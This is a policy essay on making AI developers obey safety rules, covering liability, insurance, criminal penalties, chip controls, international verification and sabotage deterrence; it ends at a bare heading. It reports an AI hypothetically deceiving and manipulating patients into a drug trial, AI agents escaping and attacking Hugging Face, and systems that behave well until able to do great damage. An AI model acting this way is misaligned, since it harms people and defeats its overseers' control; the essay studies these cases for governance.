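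Now suppose the company has a turnover of $20 billion and risks a fine of 3% of it, the EU's maximum for large companies. The fine would be $600 million, which is more than the $500 million gain. But the company has only a 50% chance of being fined, so the violation costs it $300 million on average and still leaves it $200 million ahead. The same fine would deter it if the chance of punishment rose above 83%, so an authority that can't raise its fines can sometimes deter violations by catching more violators.

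A start-up that owns $100 million and risks a fine of $2 billion is harder to deter, because nobody can collect more than it has. This is true even though the expected fine on paper is $1 billion, twice the gain. If the start-up breaks the rule and gets away with it, it ends up with $600 million. If the authority catches it, it has nothing left. That averages $300 million, compared with $100 million if it had obeyed. Raising the fine to $20 billion would not deter it any better.

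This calculation applies only to developers who make it and get it roughly right. A careless developer may not know about the rule, or may be so sure its model is harmless that it expects no trouble. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out a similar weakness in damages, which is that the companies most eager to release may be those that most overrate their own safety. A malicious developer may want the harm itself. Officials who run a state project answer to their superiors and don't pay fines out of their own budgets for long.

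### Rules beforehand or lawsuits afterwards

An authority can fine a company for breaking a rule even if nobody gets hurt. Tort law instead lets people who have suffered harm sue whoever caused it, and it already covers AI developers, as it covers everyone else. The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations for choosing between regulation and liability:

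- **Who knows the risk?** If the developer understands it better than officials do, the threat of a lawsuit lets the developer pick the best precautions. If officials know more, they should write the rule.
- **Who can pay?** The threat is weak against a company that couldn't pay for the harm.
- **Who can escape a lawsuit?** It is also weak if victims can't tell who harmed them.
- **What does each system cost to run?** Courts have work to do only after an accident, while a regulator has to supervise everyone.

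Applied to three of the developers in this story, they give different answers:

| | Careless start-up | Large laboratory | Malicious group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Perhaps nobody has it, since the start-up hasn't tested | The laboratory knows far more than officials | The group knows its plan and hides it |
| Ability to pay | Little | Billions, but not enough for a catastrophe | Little that a court could find |
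| Chance of escaping a lawsuit | High if victims can't trace the model | Lower, though the cause may be hard to prove | Very high |
| Cost of running the system | Supervision is expensive if there are many start-ups | Supervision is cheap, since there are few laboratories | Police and intelligence work, whatever the law |
| Better choice | Rules beforehand | Both | Criminal law, and keeping weights and chips out of reach |

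The answer for large laboratories is consistent with *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984). In that model, regulators make mistakes because they lack information, and liability deters too little because some injurers escape suit or can't pay. Neither regulation nor liability is always better, and using both is generally best.

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it couldn't pay the damages or fines that a court might impose. Such a company also spends too little on safety. Say a $10 million precaution cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%, which is worth $50 million to society. A company with $200 million can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves it only $1 million on average, and the company won't buy it. Only a company with at least $2 billion to lose would save enough to cover the cost. A large laboratory has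 more than that to lose, but it too becomes judgment-proof if the disaster is big enough.

### How a voluntary standard can decide a lawsuit

In most accident cases, the victim has to prove negligence: that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A 2024 example from van der Merwe and colleagues looks a lot like the accidents of 2026. Researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and damages machines around the world. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it plausible that the company would be liable.

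Courts look at industry practice to decide what reasonable care requires, and they treat a departure from industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. A start-up could therefore lose a case because of a standard it never adopted. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues conclude in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that voluntary standards already carry legal force. One of their examples is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, which the law does not generally require AI companies to follow.

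An industry can't protect itself from liability by agreeing on a low standard. In 1932 an American court considered the loss of cargo by a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the cargo and found a breach of the duty of care. If all the leading AI companies stopped testing for some danger, a victim could still argue that the test would have cost little compared with the harm.

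The victim would need experts to say so, and many of the best ones have professional or social ties to the companies. Courts have also decided hardly any cases about general-purpose models, and each of the 50 states has its own tort law. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a deeper problem is how narrowly courts define carelessness. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but not whether the developer should have released a model that nobody understood well. If those tests aren't good enough, a developer can run all of them, cause a disaster and owe nothing.

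### Paying for harm without fault

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, shows how this changes behaviour. Let x be the money spent on care, q(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm. The best level of care makes

x + q(x)h

as small as possible. Under strict liability the developer bears both parts of this cost, so it chooses the best level. Under negligence it pays damages only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires the best level, the developer spends exactly that much. Both rules therefore lead to the same care, at least for a developer that can pay.

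Negligence and strict liability differ in how often the developer takes the risk at all. Suppose a release would earn $30 million before safety costs, the best precautions cost $10 million, and the remaining expected harm is $40 million. Under negligence, the developer takes the precautions, releases the model and makes $20 million, while other people bear the expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would also have to pay for the harm and would lose $20 million on average, so it doesn't release the model.

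That is the right result only if the developer's earnings reflect all the benefits. If the release also gave other people $25 million in benefits that the developer couldn't charge for, it would leave the world $5 million better off, but strict liability would have blocked it. Van der Merwe and colleagues raise this concern and think the right mixture of the two rules needs more study.

Strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because they have to measure the harm but don't have to work out the best level of care. This is a considerable advantage in AI, where the companies themselves disagree about what good care looks like.

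American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil argues that they should treat frontier AI the same way. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider that conceivable, but note that judges rarely add new activities to the category and usually stop applying the rule once a dangerous object has left its maker's control. A developer that had published its model's weights could therefore argue that the model was no longer under its control.

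In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) find the case for product liability weak for a wide range of products, partly because companies that sell unsafe goods lose customers anyway. But they treat liability to strangers separately. A person who catches an engineered disease was never the developer's customer, so the developer does not lose that person's business.

The EU abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025, but its revised directive on defective products covers software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised directive into national law.

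### Charging for near misses

No court could collect damages for a million deaths, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Weil proposes making developers pay earlier, when a smaller accident shows that they were running a much larger risk. The victims would get ordinary compensation plus punitive damages, an extra sum that reflects the catastrophe that might have happened.

His example is an AI system that recruits patients for a drug trial. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The injuries are serious, but a company can pay compensation for them. The incident also reveals that the system deceives people to reach its goals. A system with the same tendency might have done far more harm if it had waited for a better opportunity.

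The method depends on how many near misses there are for each catastrophe. If there are N, and a developer can pay at most M each time, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe of up to N × M. Suppose M is $10 billion. With 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, the limit is $10 trillion, the cost of a million deaths at $10 million each. With only ten, it is $100 billion, or 1% of that cost. Weil accepts that his proposal fails if near misses are rare, and says that AI systems might then need approval before release, as drugs do. He also fears that the most dangerous systems will behave well until they can do great damage, which would make near misses rare.

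The attack on Hugging Face is a possible test case. A court would have to estimate how likely such an escape was to end in catastrophe, and nobody has a reliable method for that. Someone would also have to be willing to sue. A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post about the attack, thought that Hugging Face could claim its clean-up costs, but that technology companies prefer to stay on good terms so that they keep sharing security information.

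The US Constitution is another obstacle because it limits punitive damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. It has sometimes allowed more where the defendant's conduct could have done much greater harm, and in 1993 it upheld an award 526 times the compensation. But in 2007 it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case, which would include almost all the victims of an imagined catastrophe.

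### Compulsory insurance

A government could require developers to carry liability insurance worth more than their assets. A start-up with $100 million in assets might need $5 billion of cover. If an insurer puts the chance of a full claim at 1% a year, it will charge at least $50 million a year. If better security halves that chance, the price can fall to $25 million. Even a founder who never thinks about lawsuits would notice that saving on this year's bill.

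This works only if insurers can tell safe developers from dangerous ones and actually check. Van der Merwe and colleagues report doubts about how closely insurers supervise their customers. Insurers also normally limit what they pay, and they may refuse to cover a risk that nobody can estimate.

In 1976, the US government wanted to vaccinate the population against swine flu. Epstein recounts in *Products Liability* that Congress had authorised $135 million for the programme, but the vaccine manufacturers couldn't get comprehensive liability insurance. The programme went ahead after Congress agreed that people who claimed injury would sue the government instead of the manufacturers. If no insurer would cover frontier models, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban unless the government took over part of the risk.

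The United States shares the risk of nuclear accidents under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires insurance and caps the industry's liability. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap ensures quick compensation but does nothing to limit the harm. Weil thinks a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes, because a developer has no financial reason to avoid harm above the cap.

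### Executives and prison

Shareholders bear the cost of a fine, and the manager who skipped safety tests may have left by the time the company pays. Making executives personally liable puts some of the cost on the people who make the decisions. But few of them could pay $1 billion, and companies often insure their directors against lawsuits. Prison works even on people with no money, so it is one of the few penalties that could deter the founders of a start-up that couldn't pay a court judgment.

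The Sanders-Casar bill to ban superintelligence relies heavily on such penalties. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly violate it could go to prison for up to 20 years. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that other people involved would face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A company could be forced to dissolve, according to MeriTalk, a penalty the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Dissolution alone wouldn't worry the founders of a failing start-up much, since they could start another one.

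In criminal law, "recklessly" usually means that someone knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway. A careless founder who never asked about risks might therefore not be guilty, though one who ignored a warning from staff could be.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, compares the bill's prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But unlike people who build a nuclear bomb, who know what they are building, an AI developer may find out only after training that its model meets the bill's definition of superintelligence. The bill's temporary pause is much easier to obey and enforce because it applies to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and a developer can calculate in advance how many operations training will use.

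In September, when Republicans controlled Congress, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass. Since the elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for Democrats to put the pause and the ban at the top of their agenda. Support isn't universal even among people worried about the technology. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

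The forum post on no-fault liability proposes another extension of criminal law, under which whoever deploys a model would be criminally liable for its actions as if they were the deployer's own. Where a crime requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had that intent. Under this rule, OpenAI would count as having hacked Hugging Face. One reader objected that if a dog bites someone, its owner should pay the medical bills but shouldn't be tried as if the owner had bitten the person. Another pointed out that people could set up shell companies to take the blame.

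A third reader suggested forbidding anyone to run the offending model until its maker had shown it was safer. This would hurt even a company with no money, because the model is often its most valuable asset. But as another reader objected, it would also shut down innocent businesses that had built products on the model.

### When the cause is hard to prove

If a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Even if she does, the developer can blame the criminal. American courts usually accept this defence if the misuse was unforeseeable, and some have rejected claims against gun makers even when the misuse was foreseeable.

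AI companies will find it difficult to call misuse unforeseeable after publishing frameworks that describe it. Nuclear law offers a precedent for liability in such cases, since operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' own security was inadequate. Legislatures can also shift the burden of proof, for instance by requiring a developer that kept no records to show that its model didn't cause the harm. A regulator that fines a company for skipping a test doesn't have to prove that anyone was hurt.

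### When harm comes too late for a court

Tort cases can take years, sometimes decades, and most settle before a judge has clarified the law. A developer could train several generations of models before the first case reached a verdict. A large enough catastrophe might also leave no working court to hear the claims.

This is a strong objection to relying on damages alone. It is weaker against penalties for violations such as training without a licence or leaving weights unprotected, because an authority can impose those penalties before any harm occurs. But lawmakers must write the rules in advance, so the limits of what regulators know become a problem again.

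### When penalties discourage reporting

Under negligence law, a company can lose a case because of a document showing that it knew about a danger, so it may prefer not to investigate. Heavier penalties strengthen the incentive to avoid finding or reporting problems. An engineer who could lose ten years of work, for example, has a reason to keep quiet about a colleague's mistake. OpenAI published a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack, but its lawyers might have advised against publishing it if executives had faced prison.

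Strict liability removes part of the problem because developers can't use ignorance as a defence. A legislature can also require developers to look for risks and record them, and let courts treat those records as evidence of care. According to Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno*, the Sanders-Casar bill includes possible exemptions for whistleblowers from the industry ban.

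Lower fines for companies that report their own violations would also help. If the full fine is $1 billion and the authority discovers half of all violations, a company that hides a violation will pay $500 million on average. It will therefore report itself if the fine for doing so is $200 million, but not if it is the full $1 billion.

### When small and open developers leave

Liability, like licensing, burdens small companies most. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* argues that courts handle uncertain risks badly, so liability often keeps out new products that would have reduced accidents. Weil replies that liability slows development only when the expected harm approaches the benefits, and that society should want developers to slow down at that point.

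His reply is less convincing for open-weight models. A developer that gives its model away can't raise the price to cover damages. A careful university might withdraw while a careless group with no assets carries on.

One remedy is to reserve the heaviest liability for models with highly dangerous abilities, which would spare most open developers. Another is to bar lawsuits against any developer that has passed specified tests. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that this protection would give companies less reason to do more than the tests require, and could stop safety practices from improving while the field is still learning. If the protection expired every year or two, the regulator would have to update the tests before renewing it.

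## Developers and states beyond the reach of domestic law

A court can fine a company only if it can reach the company's money, and it can imprison a manager only if police can make an arrest. Either penalty is unlikely when a laboratory abroad trains a dangerous model with its own government's approval. Another government that fears the model can restrict what the laboratory gets from other countries, such as chips, customers and access to better models, or try to reach an agreement with the laboratory's government.

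### How a foreign developer gets a dangerous model

A foreign developer can train a model on chips it owns or rents, steal a finished model's weights, or train its own model on the answers of a better one. Each calls for a different measure:

| Source of the model | Matching measure | Who carries it out | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on its own chips | Export controls and conditions on sales | Chip companies, customs officials | Smuggled chips, and chips made at home |
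| Training on rented chips | Licences and customer checks for data centres | Data centres in other countries | Data centres that don't need American chips |
| Stolen weights | Security duties for the original developer, sanctions on the thief | The original developer, with government help | Nobody can take the copy back |
| Another model's answers | Limits on access, sanctions | The company that sells access | Honest customers need the same answers |

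A developer that steals a model's weights gets what the original company paid to develop, so a domestic duty to guard weights has much of its effect abroad. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) uses RAND's scale of five security levels. A company at the third level can probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, but only the top of the scale is meant to stop a capable state. No AI company had reached even the third level when Belfield wrote, and he expects companies to need help from intelligence agencies to reach the highest levels.

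The United States briefly had an export control on weights as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced it for certain closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes. The government never enforced the framework and formally rescinded it in November 2026, as The Vanguard USA reports. Such a control can stop a company from sending weights to a foreign partner, but it does not prevent theft.

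Training on another model's answers, known as distillation, copies less than stealing the model does. It can still save a lagging developer a lot of research, and the resulting model may lack the original's refusals. The company selling access can verify its customers, limit how much each one collects, and close suspicious accounts. Governments can also sanction the companies responsible. In spring 2026 the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

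### Rules for anyone who wants the market

Setting conditions on sales to a country's customers needs less cooperation than any other measure. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, and most foreign developers of general-purpose models must appoint a representative in the EU. China's 2023 rules on generative AI similarly let the authorities block foreign services that don't comply.

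A foreign developer will accept such rules if it earns more from the market than it spends on compliance. For example, a developer that makes €50 million a year in profit from European customers would run required tests that cost €10 million. If the tests would also delay its worldwide release, at a cost of €200 million, it would leave Europe or release there later. A military laboratory with no customers can ignore the rules.

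Market rules are also weak against open weights. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority acted against DeepSeek's chatbot over the company's handling of personal data, but people in Italy could still download the model's weights and run it themselves. American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese models since Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Even if every American company obeyed a ban, Chinese developers could still train new models.

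### Conditions on chips

A state that controls the supply of chips can influence even developers who do not seek to sell to its customers. American rules already require a Chinese company's subsidiary to have a licence for advanced chips wherever it operates, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains. The November 2026 rule on remote access extended this approach to rented computing power. Business Standard, citing the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says rented computing power could make up a quarter of China's AI capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

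The rule also puts pressure on governments. Shipments of certain advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and files reports. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* notes that officials will consider how well each country's export controls work. Countries that tolerate evasion could face restrictions on their exports to the United States.

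The United States can also attach conditions to chip sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set terms for selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. It limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what its maker ships to American customers for use in the United States. Chinese buyers must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Similar conditions could require buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities, though verifying that would take inspectors or China's help.

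Chip controls strain diplomatic relations. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, and China can restrict exports of minerals that American industry needs. The controls also give Chinese companies a stronger reason to make their own chips, which would eventually remove the leverage the controls provide.

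### Common standards among allies

If one country requires strict tests and its neighbour doesn't, a developer can move there. Belfield compares such a place to a tax haven and calls it a "compute haven". To prevent this, allies can agree on thresholds, security levels and tests, and write them into their own laws.

Some of the institutions needed to set international standards already exist. In 2024, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the United States and the EU agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. If the institutes agree on the best way to test for a certain danger and each government then requires that test, the result is in effect an international standard. Developers would also benefit, because they could run one test instead of a slightly different version for each country.

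Allies can do this without China, and together they control nearly every important step in making advanced chips. But a standard binds only developers in countries whose governments enforce it. The United States has the most to regulate, but as of December 2026 it still has no binding federal safety rules for frontier developers, which makes it the weakest member of this arrangement.

### An inspectorate and a chip treaty

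Belfield proposes four institutions that would build on one another:

1. **Domestic regulation.** Each country makes its own rules for large training runs and releases, which could grow into a licensing system.
2. **An International AI Agency.** It would develop common safeguards and check compliance, at first remotely and later through visits to data centres. It would also help countries share in the benefits of AI.
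3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Members would not export large quantities of the best chips to countries that the agency had not found compliant.
4. **A joint project.** The United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training runs together at well-guarded sites.

The agency is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has promoted peaceful nuclear technology since 1957 and inspects nuclear sites. The chip agreement copies the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to countries outside the IAEA's safeguards. Access to chips would give states a reason to join the agency and keep following its rules. Belfield argues that stockpiling chips and then leaving would not work for long, because new generations soon make old chips uncompetitive.

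Belfield also answers three common objections to the nuclear comparison. The first is that states agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons but don't agree about the danger of AI. He replies that tests of new models will supply evidence. The second is that software is harder to control than uranium. He replies that training needs expensive, visible equipment. Many steps in chip production depend on one to three companies, while each controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The third is that the IAEA has failed, but Belfield says most assessments credit it with considerable success in monitoring and building agreement on safeguards.

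His second answer depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power. He admits that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken his argument. Algorithms and multi-site training have both advanced since 2024.

The scheme would also let only some countries buy the best chips. Gulf states that import many chips could resent this, much as some countries resent the nuclear treaty. China might see the agreement as another attempt to hold it back. Belfield replies that export controls already exist, and that his agreement would at least offer a way out of them. Still, he expects the agency to start with American allies and without China, the country that most worries the US government.

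The joint project addresses a different problem, the race between allied companies, because members would eventually merge their own frontier projects into it. It would do little to restrain a rival state, which might speed up its AI development in response. If the project's safety checks were poor, the allies would have no careful competitor left to expose the mistake.

### A worldwide limit on computing power

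A global limit requires the most cooperation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone from training a model with more than an agreed amount of compute. It recommends compute rather than capability tests as the trigger because tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose technical limits in chips that would block oversized training runs, registries that would track chips and their users, and laws that would set production quotas and export controls. They compare this system to income tax. The law defines what people owe, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors look for cheating. In the same way, states would set the limit, chips and suppliers would prevent most violations, and inspectors would look for the rest.

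The right limit would change over time, so an expert panel would lower it when a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. The initial limit would be harder to choose. Regulatory proposals often mention 10^25 operations, but by Belfield's figures, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twice that to train. A limit at that level would bar companies from retraining models of a size they have sold for years. A higher limit would restrict them less but might allow dangerous models.

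The plan from Al Ramiah and colleagues is most useful as preparation, and they don't claim that the political will exists or that the chip technology is ready. If a disaster made governments want a pause, they would need a chip registry and trained inspectors already in place, because both take years to develop.

### How states could verify an agreement

Suppose two rival states agree that neither will allow a training run above 10^26 operations unless inspectors from both approve it. Each fears the other will cheat, so the agreement needs a way to check compliance.

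Each state declares its large data centres, its chips and its planned training runs. For example, a state might declare 970,000 advanced chips and report scrapping another 10,000.

**Inspection.** Inspectors visit the declared sites and examine chips at random to see whether they are present and nobody has tampered with them. If a fraction f of the chips at a site is missing or altered, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one of them is about

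1 − (1 − f)^n

With f at 1% and a sample of 300, the chance is about 95%. The sample can stay this small even at a site with 100,000 chips, so inspectors don't need to count every chip or read anyone's code.

Inspectors can't find undeclared sites by sampling, so they compare the state's declaration with other evidence, such as chip sales, electricity use and satellite images. If manufacturers' records show that the state received a million chips, 20,000 are unaccounted for. At the speeds assumed for the earlier hidden training run, 20,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 145 days. An annual inspection might come too late, but monthly checks would leave time to respond.

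The inspectors first ask for an explanation, since the chips may be in a warehouse. If the explanation is unconvincing, they demand to visit a suspected site. A refusal could lead to a halt in chip deliveries, then sanctions, and finally the end of the other state's restraint.

The response to violations is the weakest part of the nuclear precedent. In the early 1990s, IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's declaration of its plutonium didn't match their measurements. The agency reported this to the UN Security Council in 1993. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty ten years later and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had caught the cheating in time, but no government managed to stop it. The two most important states in AI both have a veto in the Security Council. Suppliers can cut off a state that imports its chips, but a state that makes good chips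 itself would have much less to lose.

Inspections also risk exposing secrets. Belfield writes that Soviet objections to inspections blocked arms control for years, and that early agreements relied on satellites and spies instead. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons. AI companies and armies would object for similar reasons.

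### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Without an agreement, a state might threaten to sabotage a project it considers too dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". A state that seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI, or to lose control of it, could expect its rivals to disrupt the work. They might start with covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, go as far as bombing a data centre. Because every state would know this, none would try to gain such power.

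Hendrycks and his co-authors think the major powers are already in roughly this position, because their data centres are hard to defend. They want to make it more stable through clear warnings, data centres far from cities, and enough openness that nobody attacks a harmless project by mistake. The main attraction of this arrangement is that it doesn't rely on trust or a treaty.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak, however. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state trying to stop a rival's AI project would have to strike first, based on evidence about what the rival's model might soon do. Even OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, so a foreign intelligence service could easily misjudge a secret project. The state might then strike too late, or attack a project that posed no special danger.

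A threat to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed state is also hard to believe, and carrying it out could start a war worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. A threat of covert sabotage is easier to believe, but the sabotage may not achieve much. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010 but only delayed the nuclear programme. A developer that expected sabotage would copy its model weights, spread out its chips and hide its work, which would make later inspections harder.

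Finally, the threat is aimed at projects close to dominance. A careless company a year behind the frontier might never provoke it but could still release a model that helps someone make a weapon. Deterrence may restrain a state that thinks carefully about its rivals, but it is a poor substitute for safety rules.

### Diplomacy in December 2026

The United States and China have talked about AI risk since 2023, with long interruptions. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, Chinese officials treated the American concern about runaway AI as academic and changed the subject to export controls. In November 2024, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both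 governments in spring 2026.

President Trump and President Xi agreed in May to begin a dialogue, and in September to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to exchange good practices for testing models before release (HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026)). After the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Nothing announced so far limits what a developer in either country may train.

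Even the warning channel depends on domestic rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo points out that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on which incidents to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

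A treaty with inspections looks further away. On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme to control AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'*. On the same day 20 countries, including Canada, Germany and Turkey, published a statement on frontier AI, proposing to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Neither the United States nor China signed. China says it wants the UN to have a central role, according to Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, but that doesn't commit it to admitting inspectors.

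The EU has renewed its push for a global pact since the American midterm elections. According to Uuk's summary of a *Financial Times* report, European officials hope that a weakened Trump and voters' anger at technology companies will make agreement easier. They are working through the G7, the G20 and the UN. A Democratic Congress could pass domestic rules that make cooperation easier, but the president negotiates with other countries, and a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

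Canada has the most specific proposal, a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. Artificial Intelligence Minister Evan Solomon said the new body would evaluate models before release (Narcity, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). On 3 December he called it urgent but would not confirm that it would be created (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026). If it closely followed the Financial Stability Board's design, it would have no power to stop a release. It could still give governments a shared set of test results, which they would need for any stronger measures.

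### China's own rules

China regulates its AI developers and enforces its rules. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if they offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China said it dealt with more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules in the first stage of a 2025 campaign. In 2026, Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents, according to TAG24.

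The tests mostly concern what a chatbot might say. A 2024 technical document lists 31 risks, including threats to the political system, discrimination and violations of privacy. The assessment for public services doesn't apply to a company that builds a model only for research or its own use, so it would not have covered an accident like the one at Hugging Face. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee published a voluntary framework that discusses loss of control and help with weapons.

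China already has officials who can delay a release and punish a company, so an agreement with Beijing would not need to create a regulator. The agreement would have to add tests for catastrophic abilities, cover models before release, and give outsiders some way to confirm the results.

### Whether others will build it anyway

Opponents of domestic limits argue that foreign developers will build dangerous models anyway, so a country that restrains its own companies only gives the lead to less careful ones. Trump summarized the stakes in September as "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" (Mint's *'Russia hoax'! Trump rejects 'globalist scheme' to control AI at UNGA speech*). The argument assumes that foreign developers can keep up their pace alone, that the limits would erase the country's lead, and that foreign developers are less careful.

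Chinese developers still rely on foreign technology. They rent foreign chips, and Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that several of them trained their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow them to buy. His claim is unconfirmed. To the extent that Chinese developers depend on American chips or copy American models, controls on those chips and models would slow them too. If American developers advanced more slowly, Chinese developers would also have less to copy.

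How much a domestic limit reduces a country's lead over foreign developers depends on the kind of limit. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and a new law adds a two-month review before every release. If companies train their next model while they wait, every release comes two months later than it would have, so the lead falls once, to six months, rather than by two months with every model. If a rule instead slows all research by 20% while foreign developers keep their pace, the eight-month lead shrinks by a fifth of a month every month and disappears after 40 months, compared with eight months under a complete halt.

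A duty to guard model weights can even protect the lead, because it makes theft harder. The objection therefore has little force against security rules and short reviews, but it is strong against a long pause by one country. A legislature could address this by having a pause begin only after inspectors confirmed that the other side had stopped too.

The evidence on whether Chinese companies are more careless than American ones is mixed. The Chinese companies in the July safety index scored well below the leading American ones, but so did xAI, and outsiders know less about what Chinese companies do in private. The known agent escapes of 2026 happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, and limits on those two companies would have reduced the risk of those escapes whatever anyone in China did.

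Each side can also use the other as an excuse not to slow down. McGuire observes that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and Chinese officials can point to Trump's speeches as proof that Washington won't slow down. A government with no power to inspect its own laboratories can't credibly offer to change this, because it can't show a rival that those laboratories would keep a promise.

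## Limiting the harm from models nobody stopped

Some dangerous models will get past every measure described so far, because a foreign developer ignored the rules, a thief copied the weights, or nobody realised what the model could do. Other people can still reduce the damage by patching software, stockpiling masks or keeping backup generators in hospitals. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this adaptation, and defines it as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which abilities exist and who has them.

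Bernardi and colleagues argue that adaptation becomes more important as AI gets cheaper to build. In 2020 the computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. A rule covering everyone who could build such a model would eventually reach small firms and perhaps private citizens, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable.

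### One attack, three chances to limit it

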